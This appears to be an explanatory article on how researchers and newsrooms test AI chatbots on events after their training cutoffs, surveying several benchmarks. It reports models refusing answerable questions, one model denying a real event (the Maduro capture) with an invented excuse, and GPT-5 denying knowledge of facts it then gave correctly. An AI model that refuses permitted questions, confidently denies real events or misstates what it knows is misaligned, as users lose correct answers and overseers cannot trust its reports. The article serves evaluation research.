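# Measuring how reliable AI models are on events after their training

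## What can go wrong when a model is asked about recent events

A large language model learns from documents written up to a certain date. People keep using the model for months or years afterwards, and they ask it about elections, deaths, prices and wars that its training never covered. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about one in ten US adults consulted chatbots for news at least sometimes. Researchers and newsrooms have built tests to measure how often the answers are correct.

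On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, recounted the episode in the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Perplexity, whose makers promise content "sourced from the Web in real time", also rejected the premise of the question and attributed any sensational claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. In a post the same day, *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

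Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour and pointed to the *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024. The raid was therefore a *post-cutoff event*, and could not have been part of the model's *parametric knowledge*, which is what it can state from training alone. The usual remedy is *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents, mostly by web search, and gives them to the model when it answers. A *closed-book test* allows no search or documents, while a search-enabled test lets the system look things up first.

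Cutoffs have since moved closer to the present. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of its current models, so in early December 2026 even these models lack at least five months of news. These dates are *stated cutoffs*, meaning the developers' own figures, and a model's knowledge may not end sharply at them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives one date for the end of the training data and another for the "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model knows the most and is most dependable, although both fall in June 2026 for that model. Testers have to ask the model questions to find its *effective cutoff*, the point where its knowledge actually stops.

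ChatGPT's September 2024 cutoff explains why it could not know about the raid from training, but not why it failed to look it up. When the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search, which the companies make by rules they do not publish. Marcus suspected instead that OpenAI had patched that one problem, because he could not reproduce the failure in his own attempts a couple of hours after reading about it.

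*How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), published by the Indian news site Republic World on 5 January, describes a test in which Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture while ChatGPT treated the reports as speculative. A few questions later, ChatGPT answered that Donald Trump was not the sitting US president, which stopped being true on 20 January 2025. The article puts the cutoff of OpenAI's latest model at 31 August 2025, seven months after the inauguration, so either an older model produced the reply or the newer one was less up to date than its stated cutoff implied.

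ChatGPT passed two of the four informal tests run over three days, but four tests are too few to establish a failure rate. A benchmark asks many questions under the same conditions and compares each reply with a *gold answer*, the answer the test's makers treat as correct. An *LLM judge*, a second language model, often decides whether the two match. In a *static benchmark*, the questions stay fixed after publication. This makes it easy to compare models over time, but later models train on text about events that were news when the makers wrote the test, and some gold answers stop being true. A *rolling benchmark* regularly replaces its questions with ones about newer events. Suzgun and colleagues followed the same principle for a fortnight in February 2026, generating 150 questions a day from that day's BBC News reports.

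### Five kinds of response

Suppose that in June 2025 someone asks "Who is the Pope?" and the model behind the chatbot has a cutoff in 2024. Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. The reply could take any of these forms:

| Response | What the reply might be | Confabulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Leo XIV." | No |
| Stale answer | "Francis." | No |
| Invented detail | "Pius XIII, elected in March." | Yes |
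| Denial | "Francis is alive. Reports of a new pope are false." | Yes |
| Abstention | "My information ends in 2024, so I can't tell you who is Pope now." | No |

A *confabulation* is a confident answer that neither training nor the available evidence supports. The invented Pius XIII is one. So is the denial, though it can look like caution. Text that ends in 2024 gives no grounds for saying whether a pope died in 2025. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro was the same kind of confabulation as the denial, and it included an invented explanation that sensational headlines and social media had confused the user.

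A *stale answer* is one that was once true but is now out of date. It can mislead a reader just as badly, but the training data did support it, so the model has little basis for marking it as doubtful. In the weeks after Pope Leo's election, some assistants still answered "Francis" when asked who the pope was. The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says* reports that ChatGPT gave this answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and Copilot and Gemini gave it to the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO. The broadcasters were taking part in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with 22 public media organisations in 18 countries.

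*Abstention* means declining to answer or stating that the answer is not known, as distinct from refusing a dangerous request on safety grounds. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) separates two honest ways to abstain in its training material, which gives the model an imaginary cutoff of December 2035. If a question concerns a made-up event dated between 2030 and 2035, within the period that training covered, the preferred reply is that the knowledge base has no record of it. If the event is dated 2036 or later, the preferred reply is that it falls after the cutoff. Neither reply turns missing information into a claim that the event never happened, which was the error about Maduro.

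Some replies fit more than one row of the table. Perplexity's said that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", and CJR allows that this makes the answer technically accurate. That seems generous, because although the dated claim was accurate, the same reply also denied, without giving a date, that any invasion had led to his capture. In effect, it treated a true statement as a *false premise*, an untrue statement that a question presents as fact. The opposite mistake is to accept a premise that really is false, and a chatbot may well do this more often if its makers have tuned it to stop contradicting users about surprising news.

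Researchers do not all use "confabulation" in the same way. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for confident errors that persist however the question is reworded. If some rewording brings out the right answer, the model had the fact and misapplied it, and the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. Confident errors about post-cutoff events will mostly be confabulations by this test too, since no rewording can bring out a fact that training never supplied. However, the test also counts the outdated answer "Francis" to a question about the current pope as a confabulation, which the other usage does not.

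The same paper does not count expressed uncertainty as hallucination, even when it comes with a hedged guess such as "I am not sure but maybe". Most of the field has not made this distinction. The team audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors the team surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be separated, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include honest refusals as errors.

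### Why the remedies pull against each other

A developer who wants fewer bad answers about recent events can make the model answer more readily, abstain more readily, or search, but each of these changes makes something else worse.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured the first two problems in a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei asked it 488 questions about post-cutoff events without letting it look anything up. The model got 95 right, refused 147 and got 246 wrong. Kazei then altered the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes from the question just before it produces the first word of a reply, to steer it away from refusing. Most of the refusals became confabulations, and the originally correct answers stayed the same. The intervention changed whether the model attempted an answer, but the model had little knowledge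 to draw on for the questions it had refused.

The opposite policy is for the same model to refuse every question about events after its cutoff. This would eliminate all 246 wrong answers but also the 95 correct ones, or roughly one correct answer lost for every two and a half wrong ones avoided. More selective refusals would lose fewer correct answers, but Qwen's own refusals were not well targeted. All 147 were on post-cutoff questions, nearly all of which named a year. On 296 questions about earlier matters, the model gave 156 wrong answers and never refused. Its refusals seem to have depended more on the date in the question than on whether it could answer correctly.

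These proportions will not carry over to a large commercial model. Kazei wrote most of the post-cutoff questions to draw out refusals, left 400 of the gold answers unverified, and used Qwen itself as the judge, although a second judge with web access largely agreed with its labels. An unverified gold answer can affect whether a reply is marked right or wrong but not whether it counts as a refusal, so the refusal count is more reliable than the rest of the result.

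Newsrooms have their own reasons to dislike it when a model declines to answer. The BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the broadcasters' study lists both refusing legitimate news questions and using an over-confident tone as failures. People disagree about how many marks a model should lose for refusing.

Search can give a model information about events after its training, but the answer may then be wrong because of what the search finds. In the EBU study, Copilot was asked whether bird flu was a concern and replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds* reports that the source was a BBC article from 2006. Gemini apparently treated a comedian's satirical column about Elon Musk as fact. Testers can provoke this kind of error by planting a wrong answer in a document they give the model. They then count how often the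 model repeats it, which is called *false-answer adoption*.

Suzgun and colleagues tested six commercial chatbots and traced over 70% of their errors to retrieval, where the chatbot either found the wrong source or failed to find relevant content. Given a correct source, the chatbots almost always extracted the correct answer. When a search turns up nothing useful, the system must again either answer anyway or abstain.

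### Reporting an event and forecasting one

Reporting a recent event means finding out what happened, and usually somebody has already published the answer. "Did US forces capture Maduro?" could be answered this way on the afternoon of 3 January. A week earlier, "Will US forces capture Maduro?" called for a forecast, and the best anyone could have offered was a probability based on judgement about what was likely. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to something that then happens has not necessarily made a mistake.

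For a model working closed-book the two blur together, because everything after the cutoff is equally unseen. Judged from September 2024, the capture of a sitting president by US forces was improbable. "That didn't happen" is more or less what that forecast becomes when a chatbot delivers it as a report. (This is a reading of the reply, of course, and not something anyone observed inside ChatGPT.)

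Some correct closed-book answers also seem to be forecasts. Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on five-option questions about news from after their cutoffs. The chatbots picked the right option 89–97% of the time with web search and 51–61% without it, while blind guessing would give 20%. The above-chance accuracy without search presumably came from background knowledge and from judging which option sounded likely. That skill is useful, but a reader would be wrong to treat the resulting answers as news.

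A model may know that an event was planned without knowing whether it happened. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trains models to reason as if it were a given date. Under its instructions for criticising answers, an answer may state that an event was scheduled, announced or expected if people could have known that by the given date, but not that the event took place, or that somebody won, if that came later. For example, a model with a 2024 cutoff can correctly state that Los Angeles is due to host the 2028 Olympics, but in the autumn of 2028 it would need a document before it could state that the Games went ahead.

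### The model alone or the deployed assistant

A measurement may test the model alone, as Kazei's does, or the *deployed assistant*, which is the whole product a user meets (model, search system, instructions and filters). Suzgun and colleagues chose to test the product, reasoning that the combination determines the quality of the information people receive.

A model's score can differ considerably between answering from memory and answering with search. FACTS, a set of factuality tests, includes a separate part for each. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that GPT-5, now an old model, scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. GPT-5 therefore trailed by about 21 points from memory but only about 6 with search. The two parts ask different questions, so the difference between a model's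 two scores does not measure how much search helps.

The argument over the Maduro replies was partly about whether the model or the product had failed. Marcus blamed the model, which he thinks stays stuck in the period of its training no matter what is attached to it. CJR blamed the product. The Tow Center called it "a product defect" when a company advertises live search but does not run it on a plain question about the day's news. A closed-book test can help assess Marcus's complaint but cannot detect the failure CJR described. Testing the product can detect both failures, but a wrong answer does not by itself show which part failed, and the company can change the search rules the next day without changing the model.

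## Finding where a model's knowledge ends and what it does past that date

A developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide for choosing events that a model hasn't learned about. The model may have learned little about events shortly before that date, because people keep writing about an event for months and years, and much of that text didn't exist yet when the developer stopped collecting data. The model can also have scattered knowledge of events after the stated cutoff, because developers train models in phases and a later phase can use newer text than the first.

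### Old text in new data

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to estimate it. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted the text. Their measure, *perplexity*, is lower when a model predicts the words of a text better. They took the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

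For older models trained on the Pile, an open text collection, this method gave March 2020, the month of the collection's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models' training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the models best matched the articles as they stood in mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found out why a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one. Much of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and new crawls pick up many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it missed copies that differed only slightly. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The Pile avoided the problem partly because its makers included their copy of Wikipedia three times. In the team's tests,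 a model trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff than one trained on the original.

An effective cutoff of this kind is the date of the text a model matches best, but the model may have learned about events that happened years later. If it was trained on five old versions of a politician's biography and one new one, it can match the old ones best and still have learned from the new one that she lost her seat. The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which developers of commercial models often don't release. A more direct way to find where a model's knowledge ends is to ask it about dated events and see when its answers start to go wrong.

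### Finding the drop in accuracy

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to find where a model's knowledge ends. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from those years, grouped them by topic within each day, and had DeepSeek V3 write about 8,400 candidate questions. They then checked every candidate by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven for each week.

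They wanted questions that nobody could have answered accurately before the news came out. "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?" failed, because the festival falls on 5 May every year. They also rejected a question from April 2022 about who had won the 2021 Grand National, which was a year-old result by then. A question that met the standard asked who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. (It was Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.)

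Each model received all the questions, with instructions to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. DeepSeek V3 then compared each answer with the gold answer and gave it 2 if the two fully agreed, 1 if the answer had some of the core ideas, and 0 if it had none. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). In a separate pass, DeepSeek V3 also marked which answers were refusals or evasions.

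The next step is to put the scores in order of event date and find where they fall. Individual scores jump about, so the team used *changepoint detection*, which looks for dates where the average level of a series shifts. Suppose a model had these monthly averages:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

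The average of the whole series, 0.9, is far from every month's value, and the squared differences add up to 3.96. Cutting the series between April and May gives two halves with averages of 1.6 and 0.2, and the squared differences from those averages add up to only 0.04. Extra cuts never increase this sum, so the method adds a penalty for each cut. With a penalty of 0.5, one cut gives a total of 0.54, compared with 3.96 for no cuts. A second cut could remove at most the remaining 0.04 but would add 0.5, so the method reports one changepoint, at the start of May. Pęzik and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT, which efficiently finds the set of cuts with the lowest penalized total and doesn't need the number of cuts in advance.

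In real data, the decline can be gradual. On the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, GPT-5 averaged 1.46 on events from June 2024, 0.91 for July, 0.89 for August, 0.51 for September, 0.36 for October and 0.03 for December. OpenAI gives the model's cutoff as 30 September 2024, and PELT put changepoints in June and October. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came on events before the stated cutoff. A little accuracy remained on events after it, though lucky guesses may account for some of that.

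Gemini 3 Pro's detected cutoff was December 2024, one month before Google's stated cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5's final drop was in January 2025, seven months before its stated cutoff of August 2025. These models are now about a year old. The leaderboard's questions stop in October 2025, which is too early to find where the current OpenAI and Anthropic models' knowledge ends.

PELT often finds two drops in one model. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model had an initial round of training that ended in early 2023, followed by more selective updates. This may be right for some models, but a dozen of the models they tested, from nine developers, have their first drop in February 2023. It would be odd for so many companies to have stopped collecting text in the same month. A common cause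 seems more likely, such as a change in how much text about later events was available to everyone. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro show no drop at that point, so the questions were still answerable. An early drop is therefore weak evidence about one developer's training schedule, and the last drop is more useful for placing a cutoff.

Two kinds of error make these dates less certain. A model that knows nothing about a tennis semi-final still has a 50% chance of picking the winner when the question names both players. The judge also makes mistakes. A model asked when the boxer George Foreman died (March 2025) might reply that he is still alive, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that the judge could give this answer a high score because it sounds reasonable. Such errors are too rare to hide a large drop in scores, but they produce a few apparently correct answers well past the cutoff.

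### Refusing as a trained habit

LLMLagBench scores a refusal as 0, the same as a wrong answer. A drop in score can therefore mean that the model lacks knowledge of later events or that it has started refusing to answer. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about events after a certain date, regardless of what it knows. LLMLagBench tracks refusals separately to distinguish the two cases.

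After the last changepoint, refusal rates for Google's models ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B, a small open model, to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma 3-4B attempted nearly all the questions about events it knew hardly anything about. The larger Gemma 3-27B refused 46% of the time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b refused 32%, even though every model had been instructed not to speculate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite problem. Google states a cutoff of January 2025, but the model's average score was zero in every month of the second half of 2024. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, it answered July 2024. It was refusing every question about events after that date, so it may well have had some knowledge of late 2024 that the scores didn't capture. To find out, a tester would have to ask the questions again in a way that discouraged refusals.

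Models are poor sources on their own cutoffs. Grok 4's self-reported cutoff was about a year before November 2024, which was both the developer's stated date and the measured one. Gpt-oss-120b's self-reported cutoff was September 2021, but its accuracy held up until September 2023 and OpenAI's stated date was July 2024. A likely reason is that training text includes many descriptions of earlier models and their cutoffs.

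Two related models provide the clearest evidence on refusing. Mistral Small 3.2 is an open model with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It refused nearly every question about events in 2025 and gave wrong answers to all 15 it attempted. Other developers trained it further to make pllum-24b-nc-chat-dpo-1507, which refused much less often. On 252 post-cutoff questions, the derived model scored 2 on 20 questions (7.9%), 1 on 10.7%, and 0 on 81.4%.

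Neither model had much knowledge of the events, and the derived model's few full marks look like guesses and judging errors. The models differed mainly in how often they answered rather than abstained. Further training had removed most of the abstention but had not added the knowledge needed to answer correctly. Kazei's steering of Qwen had a similar effect, but the Mistral pair is closer to what happens in practice, since companies often adapt open models in this way and could lose the abstention. They would miss the loss if they counted only correct answers, because the derived model would rank above the original.

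The developers of the derived model trained it on more text and also tuned how it responds. Either change could have weakened the habit, and the comparison does not show which one did.

### What models claim to know

To abstain at the right moment, a model must be able to identify roughly what it has learned. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the FinDendro benchmark, published on 30 October. The paper focuses on finance, where analysts test forecasting models on past data and need to be sure that the models had not already learned the outcomes. The benchmark has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, consisting of monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

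For most facts, the model first chose among four candidate values. In a separate prompt, each candidate appeared twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess. The researchers could then compare which facts a model got right with which ones it marked as known. They left many facts out of the accuracy measure because repeating the previous month's figure would have given the right answer. With these controls, chance accuracy was about 27%.

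The accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance on figures from after the second quarter of 2021, but the model claimed to know figures up to the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023. Someone relying on either the model's claims or Meta's date would have assumed it knew many figures that it could not pick out from four options.

These facts are all financial, which affects how to interpret the gap. On LLMLagBench's news questions, the same model still did well on events from the start of 2023, but its performance dropped for events in February and September of that year. Its claims ended at about the time its general knowledge of the news began to fail. A plausible reading is that Llama's claims about its knowledge were roughly right for events that newspapers covered heavily, but badly wrong for exact monthly figures, which appear in far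 less text. A model's effective cutoff can be two years earlier for inflation rates than for elections.

GPT-5 made the opposite error. It chose the right value for 76% of the controlled facts but claimed knowledge of only 38% of the full set. On facts it said it did not know, it was right 61% of the time. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the correct price, 55.51, as a guess. Its denials were still somewhat informative, since it was right 95% of the time when it claimed knowledge. But someone who took "I do not know" at face value would have discarded many correct answers or mistaken recall for forecasting ability.

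Telling a model to answer as of a past date made it claim prior knowledge less often but did not remove that knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume it was the end of the month before each figure, the share of answers claiming prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

The length of a gap depends on how the researchers define the end of a model's knowledge and claims. They treated knowledge as ending when accuracy fell below the midpoint between the model's 2015–2020 level and chance. With a stricter definition of when knowledge and claims had ended, Llama's gap stayed at six to seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six. So the Llama finding is fairly solid, but GPT-4o's small gap could be an artifact of the method.

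### How accuracy declines with time

Users may keep a model for a year or two, so they want to know when its performance drops and whether it then levels off or keeps getting worse. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) examined the later trend in *Are LLMs Prescient?* using Daily Oracle, a benchmark that automatically generates new questions from each day's news. Their analysis used 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.

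The questions ask for predictions, such as "Will the House Energy and Commerce Committee vote unanimously…?" If the event happened before a model's cutoff, the model may have learned the outcome in training, and the question tests memory even though it is worded as a forecast. If the event happened later, the model has to predict the outcome, so the scores below do not measure how often models report news correctly.

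Without any documents, average accuracy across the models fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%. On four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%. Dai and colleagues also calculated the average change from one year to the next, separately for events before and after each model's cutoff:

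| Model and stated cutoff | True-or-false, before | True-or-false, after | Four-option, before | Four-option, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Apr 2024 | −4.8% | −12.4% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4, Apr 2023 | −5.8% | −2.0% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5, Sept 2021 | −4.3% | −3.4% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Mar 2023 | −2.0% | −6.5% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Jul 2024 | −1.4% | −3.7% | −4.5% | −4.1% |

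Dai and colleagues emphasise GPT-4's drop in accuracy on four-option questions. The full table is more mixed, with accuracy declining more steeply after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons. For the models with 2024 cutoffs, the "after" figures also cover less than a year of events. The better-supported finding is that accuracy usually starts to decline gradually before the cutoff and continues to do so after it.

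Some of the fall came from refusals, which Dai and colleagues counted as wrong, rather than from worse predictions. Two models from the French company Mistral refused so often that they scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Mixtral-8x7B scored 36% on true-or-false questions in 2024.

Next, the researchers gave models the five most relevant articles from a keyword search, all published before the event. Recent articles helped. Old ones were less useful, and Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with them than with no articles. Retrieval also cut Mixtral's refusal rate from 14–28% to 3–15%. Even with retrieval, accuracy still declined over the years.

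Finally, Dai and colleagues gave models the article from which the software had written each question. Accuracy approached 90%, but for most models it still declined gradually for later events. This is surprising because the article contained the answer, so its date should hardly have mattered. They conclude that the models' internal representations of language and the world had gone out of date, and that developers need to keep training models on new text.

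The decline sped up around September 2021 for all the models, including those with cutoffs years later, so a model's own cutoff cannot explain the change. Dai and colleagues suggest that training collections contain more text from before that date, or that websites began to block the software that gathers it. The articles and questions may also have become harder over time. The study is fairly strong evidence that old models get worse at predicting new events, but weaker evidence that an old model is worse at reading a new article.

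### The current year and outdated facts inside a model

A model with a firm estimate of today's date could at least infer that its knowledge might be old. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found two separate estimates of the date in the models it examined. One is the year a model gives when asked. The other is implicit in its grammar. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was", and given "In 2040 there", it is more likely to continue with "will". The model's implicit current year is the one at which present and future forms become more likely than the past tense.

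For 13 models not yet trained to be assistants, the year implied by grammar differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. The grammar test also gives direct evidence that later phases of training make a model treat a later year as the present. For the open model OLMo2-1B, the implied year was 2021 after the first stage of training and 2023 after the second, which used a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

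Developers commonly put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. In one version of OLMo2-1B, this made the model state the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years. It moved the year implied by the model's grammar to the target in only 1.7% of cases. Other models varied, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 53.3%. A model can evidently name the right year without adjusting everything else to match.

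Verb tense is only distantly related to factual accuracy, but tests on a real change in the world show a similar pattern. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on the 2025 reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map. For places that the reform absorbed into larger units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time when the prompt contained no date. The other four, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave only the old answer 6–70% of the time, and adding a post-reform date to the system prompt lowered this to 0–38%. Many of the models had learned about the reform and described the new map when a question named it, but still described the old map when asked a plain question.

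An outdated answer like this is hard to catch because the model gives it with confidence, while most methods for detecting errors look for signs of uncertainty, such as a model spreading its probability over many possible words. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, and recorded the internal numbers each model computed as it began to answer. They then trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from those numbers whether the fact had changed since the model's cutoff.

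AUROC measures the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen outdated fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.83–0.95, while methods based on uncertainty or general correctness averaged 0.49–0.57. Another probe distinguished stale answers from names that had never been right, scoring 0.89–0.99. Uncertainty was a poor guide because the models often gave outdated answers with high confidence. About 31% of stale answers had higher confidence than the typical correct answer.

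It is unclear what the probes detect. A model with a 2022 cutoff has no information about a coach's dismissal in 2024, so the probes cannot be detecting stored knowledge of the change. Elbadry and colleagues think the signal reflects competition between several possible holders of a post, and they tried to rule out simpler explanations. In their main check, they put identical questions to two models whose cutoffs fell on either side of a change. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. However, the researchers trained a separate probe for each model, using labels that already depended on that model's cutoff, so the check is less decisive than it appears.

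The method also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it to test a commercial chatbot. The six models had cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. If the result holds for larger and newer models, a developer could use such a signal to decide when to run a web search, which would be more useful than waiting for the model's answers to seem unsure.

### Probing each question

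Dates can tell a tester roughly where to look, but they do not establish what a model knows about a particular event. The safer course is to ask the model each question closed-book before using the question to test anything else. *FutureBench* (2026), which studies conflicts between memory and supplied documents, does this "without assigning knowledge status from dates alone". A workable procedure would be:

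1. Record the exact model version, turn off search, and note any date in the system prompt. A company can change all of these without announcing it.
2. Find the approximate cutoff with dated questions on the subject of interest, starting at least two years before the stated cutoff. Questions about news will not locate the end of a model's knowledge of share prices.
3. Put each test question to the model in the words a user would choose. Ask it several times, and keep correct answers, stale answers, confabulations and abstentions in separate counts.
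4. Where the model was wrong or abstained, ask again, this time naming the event or inviting a best guess. *ViAdminShift* shows why both versions are necessary. The plain question can make a model look ignorant of something it has learned, and the question that names the event can make it look more up to date than its users will find it.
5. Check correct answers about events after the measured drop for guessing. Offering no options helps, as does asking for a detail that would be hard to guess, such as the score of a match as well as the winner.

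If the model fails both versions of a question, the tester can reasonably treat the event as unknown to it. If it fails only the plain version, the model has the knowledge but ordinary users will not benefit from it, so a test of the deployed assistant should count the failure.

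## Writing new questions from recent news

Once newer models have trained on reports of an event, questions about it no longer test them on events after their training. Continued testing therefore requires a steady supply of new questions, and it is surprisingly hard to write ones that are clear, correct and difficult to guess.

### Weekly quizzes and a fixed list

CNN, USA Today and The Week each publish a weekly news quiz of about ten multiple-choice questions. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) turned these quizzes into an early rolling benchmark. The team posted about 30 questions every Saturday, and anyone could submit a system's answers until the next set appeared. The team also ran six systems of its own on every set.

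In the first year this produced 1,470 questions. GPT-3 picked the right option 44.9% of the time closed-book, 43.9% with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 66.5% with five news articles from a Google search. Members of the team, using Google themselves, got 96.7% of a sample of 300 right, so the questions were easy for anyone who could look things up.

When the search went wrong, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated answer. In July 2022, one quiz asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week, and the correct answer was Boris Johnson. The search returned articles from 2021 about Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, and GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo".

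Kasai and colleagues estimated that about 12% of the questions could be answered without recent news. When Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, for example, a quiz asked what year the browser had first appeared. All the questions were in English, and most were about the US and UK. New questions depended on three news websites publishing quizzes and on researchers collecting them every week. The published data stop on 12 January 2024. To test a version of GPT-4 Turbo with a stated cutoff of December 2023, *NeoQA* (2025) had to collect another 660 questions from archived copies of the quizzes.

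Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, took a different approach. Their benchmark, FreshQA, keeps the same 600 questions and updates the answers. Researchers and paid freelancers wrote the questions, in equal numbers of four types:

| Type | Example | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | What breed of dog was Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Pembroke Welsh Corgi |
| Slow-changing | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Five |
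| Fast-changing | What is Brad Pitt's most recent film as an actor? | *Babylon* |
| False premise | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | He didn't play |

The team left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and set a next review date for each of the others. A question can also change type. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but would become an ordinary fast-changing question if he married again.

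Vu and colleagues graded each reply on a lenient standard, which checked only the main answer, and a strict one, which required every statement in the reply to be true and current. In April 2023, models without search scored from 0.8% to 46.4% on the lenient standard and from 0.8% to 32.0% on the strict one. GPT-4 never got above 15% on questions about fast-changing or recent facts.

Updating a benchmark's answers keeps it from marking correct replies wrong, but the updates have to continue, and models can still learn the new answers. A model can also be right by accident when an old answer matches the new one. In 2023, the most recent Emmy winner for best drama was *Succession*, which had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could give its old answer and be marked correct.

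### From an event to a test item

*LiveNewsBench*, released in February 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses software to write new questions instead. It is meant to test how well models search the web, so the questions must be ones models cannot answer from memory.

The process starts with Wikipedia's archive of current events, which gives a short headline and summary for each event. A language model turns these into a search query. For example, it should turn a summary saying that Thailand's Senate had passed a marriage equality bill into a query like "Thailand's Senate passes same-sex marriage bill". The software runs the query over a 14-day window and keeps only articles from about 100 approved outlets. A model, given a separate prompt, then judges whether each article is about the event, and the software drops any that are not.

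GPT-5.1 then reads the remaining articles and writes one question with a short factual answer. If there are several articles, the question must combine facts from more than one. Under its instructions, the question should also be "Google-Proof", meaning that a single search should not settle it, and should be impossible to answer with knowledge from before April 2025. It should not include phrases such as "according to the CNN article", because a person taking the test may find a different article. GPT-5.1 may skip an event, and should do so rather than write a weak question.

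One of the good examples in the instructions asks how many payloads in total were carried by the two lunar landers that SpaceX launched on 15 January 2025. The answer is 16, which will not change. One of the bad examples gives Chelsea's total prize money for the 2025 Club World Cup as $114.6 million and the share for winning the final as $40 million, then asks how much came from earlier rounds. This question can be answered by subtraction, without a search.

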